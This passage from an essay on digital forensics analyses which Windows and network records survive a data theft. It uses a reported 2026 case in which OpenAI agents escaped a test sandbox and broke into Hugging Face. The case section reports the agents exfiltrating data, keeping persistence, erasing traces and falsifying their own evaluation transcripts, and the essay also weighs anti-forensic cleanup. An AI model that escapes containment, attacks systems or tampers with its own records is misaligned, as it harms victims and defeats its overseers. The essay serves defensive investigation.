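A record can also look too new. A workstation used daily for two years should have hundreds of Prefetch files of different ages, if Prefetch is on. If the oldest is only a few days old, something emptied the folder. An intruder can set a false creation date on a file, but the change journal normally records that a program changed the file's properties.

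A mismatch between records is useful evidence of erasure only if the records should have matched. It is normal for a copy of rclone to appear in Shimcache but not in Amcache or Prefetch. But suppose SRUM's Application Resource Usage table has 23 rows for rclone and its Network Data Usage table has none, although both have rows for the browser in the same hours, so SRUM was evidently recording network use. Either rclone ran for 22 hours without sending anything, or somebody removed its rows from the network table but not from the other.

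### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own models, which had escaped an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test. The agents did some cleanup at the end, but investigators still reconstructed most of what happened.

Hugging Face published its findings on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) and replays the events in *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026). The replay contains 17,613 actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to the early afternoon of 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports 7,677 of these actions on 11 July and only 1,130 on the last day. It describes the last day's actions as exfiltration, persistence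 (keeping a way back in) and cleanup.

These are the main records that survived. Some of the reasons in the last column are inferences.

| Record | Who held it | Why it survived |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' own logs on a rented code sandbox | A customer of the cloud company Modal | Hugging Face retrieved them while it was stopping the intrusion |
| Logs from Hugging Face's processing machines and public interface | Hugging Face | The agents would have had to clean several separate systems |
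| Network flow logs | Hugging Face | Probably collected outside the database server they describe |
| Files that the agents left in public repositories | Hugging Face and outside companies | Other systems copied them automatically |
| Transcripts of the agents' work | OpenAI | OpenAI's test system made them |

The sandbox logs were the most important. The agents had administrator rights on the sandbox and had used it as a base to attack Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which the company says it obtained some of these logs during its response and matched the actions in them with its own platform logs.

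The agents could probably have deleted these unprotected records, which survived because Hugging Face reached them first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Modal itself was not breached; its customer had left an unsecured service open to the public. An investigator without access to the attackers' base would have had to rely on the platform logs alone. Some of those logs came from machines the agents had controlled, so the match with a second source made them more trustworthy.

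The agents had read from an internal database, but according to noze, network flow logs ruled out a bulk extraction from it, which is the main concern in a theft of model weights. Hugging Face could reach that conclusion without trusting the database server. According to the summary that Schneier reproduces, the only customer content accessed was five datasets, and the intrusion did not affect customers' models.

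Copies of the agents' files also existed where the agents could not delete them. The security company HiddenLayer found two public repositories in which the agents had stored tools and stolen data. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that the company catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510 of them (94%). Hugging Face also sends files from its repositories to VirusTotal for scanning, so copies would have remained there even if the agents had deleted both repositories.

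Some surviving evidence was unreadable at first. According to noze, the agents had encrypted much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets (such as passwords and access keys) that the investigators eventually recovered. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to work through the logs in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it ran an open model on its own machines.

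This cleanup may never have been finished, so the case doesn't prove that evidence survives a determined one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the last recorded action came after Hugging Face had cut off network access. The total number of actions is also unknown, so nobody can say what share of them the 17,613 represent.

The agents didn't try very hard to hide from Hugging Face. HiddenLayer calls the operation extremely noisy and notes that the agents encrypted stolen secrets but left many status messages readable. The agents were more concerned with the test's scoring system. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale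 falsifications.

### The cases nobody finds

Hugging Face's investigation is public because somebody noticed the intrusion. An intruder who erased everything is less likely to be caught, and the theft is less likely to appear in a report. Evidence therefore survives less often overall than it does in published cases.

Published cases can greatly overstate how often evidence survives. Suppose some evidence survives on the host in 50 of 100 thefts, and the owners discover and publish 80% of those thefts but only 20% of the others. The published record would then contain 40 cases with surviving evidence and 10 without, so evidence would seem to survive in 80% of thefts when the true figure is 50%.

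In general, if evidence survives in a share *s* of thefts, and owners publish a share *a* of those thefts and a share *b* of the rest, the published rate of survival is

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

The size of the error depends on how likely owners are to publish a theft that left evidence compared with one that left none. If they were ten times as likely, a published survival rate of 80% would mean a true rate of only 29%. Nobody knows the real ratio, so published cases can't give a reliable estimate of the true rate.

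The bias is probably smallest for ransomware, because the attackers announce themselves whether or not they left evidence. It is probably much larger for espionage. Ransomware cases therefore give a better picture of how well evidence survives in general, but they are a poor guide to what spies do, because a criminal who is about to send a ransom note has less reason to erase traces carefully.

Knowledge of an attack also depends on who examines the surviving evidence. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face from as early as 13 May, nearly two months before the main attack. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found surviving evidence of this months later. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go beyond what OpenAI's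 report described.

Published reports probably understate how often intruders remove these artifacts and how skilfully they do it, because investigators can only report the tampering they detect. A clumsy edit to SRUM, for example, is more likely to appear in an incident report than one that leaves no trace.

### Can an attacker clean everything?

Some people expect capable attackers to learn to clean every artifact on a host. Attackers can use the published research on where Windows keeps its records and how to read them. Cleaning used to take time and patience, which may be why many intruders did only part of it. AI agents could change that. HiddenLayer argues that defenders have long assumed attackers must limit their effort, and that the agents at Hugging Face did not. Most of what the agents tried failed, but they could keep trying.

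The opposing argument is that every act of cleaning creates a new risk for the attacker. It takes time, usually requires administrator rights, and may set off an alert or leave an entry in the change journal. Neale and colleagues similarly suspect that it is very difficult to destroy evidence completely and invisibly on desktop systems.

An invented example combines the two arguments. Suppose a host has ten records of a theft, and the intruder has a 90% chance of finding and removing each one. The chance of removing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Suppose also that each removal has a 10% chance of leaving a visible trace. The chance that ten removals leave no trace is also 35%, so the intruder removes every record without a visible trace in about 12% of cases.

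If the intruder then learns more about Windows and can remove each record 99% of the time, the chance of removing all ten rises to 90%. But the chance of removing all ten without visible signs rises only to 32%, because knowing where the records are doesn't make the deletions harder to detect. The calculation treats the ten removals as independent, but in practice an intruder would probably use a single script, which might get everything right or make the same mistake ten times.

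Better knowledge therefore helps an attacker destroy details more than it helps them hide the destruction. If a change journal records that four snapshots and a SRUM database were deleted, the investigator can tell that somebody was probably hiding something, and when. To find out whether the intruder took 1 TB of weights or nothing, the investigator needs off-host records.

A careful thief may prefer to avoid creating records, which leaves less to erase. Linux and Windows servers with default settings don't record rclone's byte count, so there is no count to erase and no erasure to find. An owner of such a server who guards only against tampering will still lack that count.
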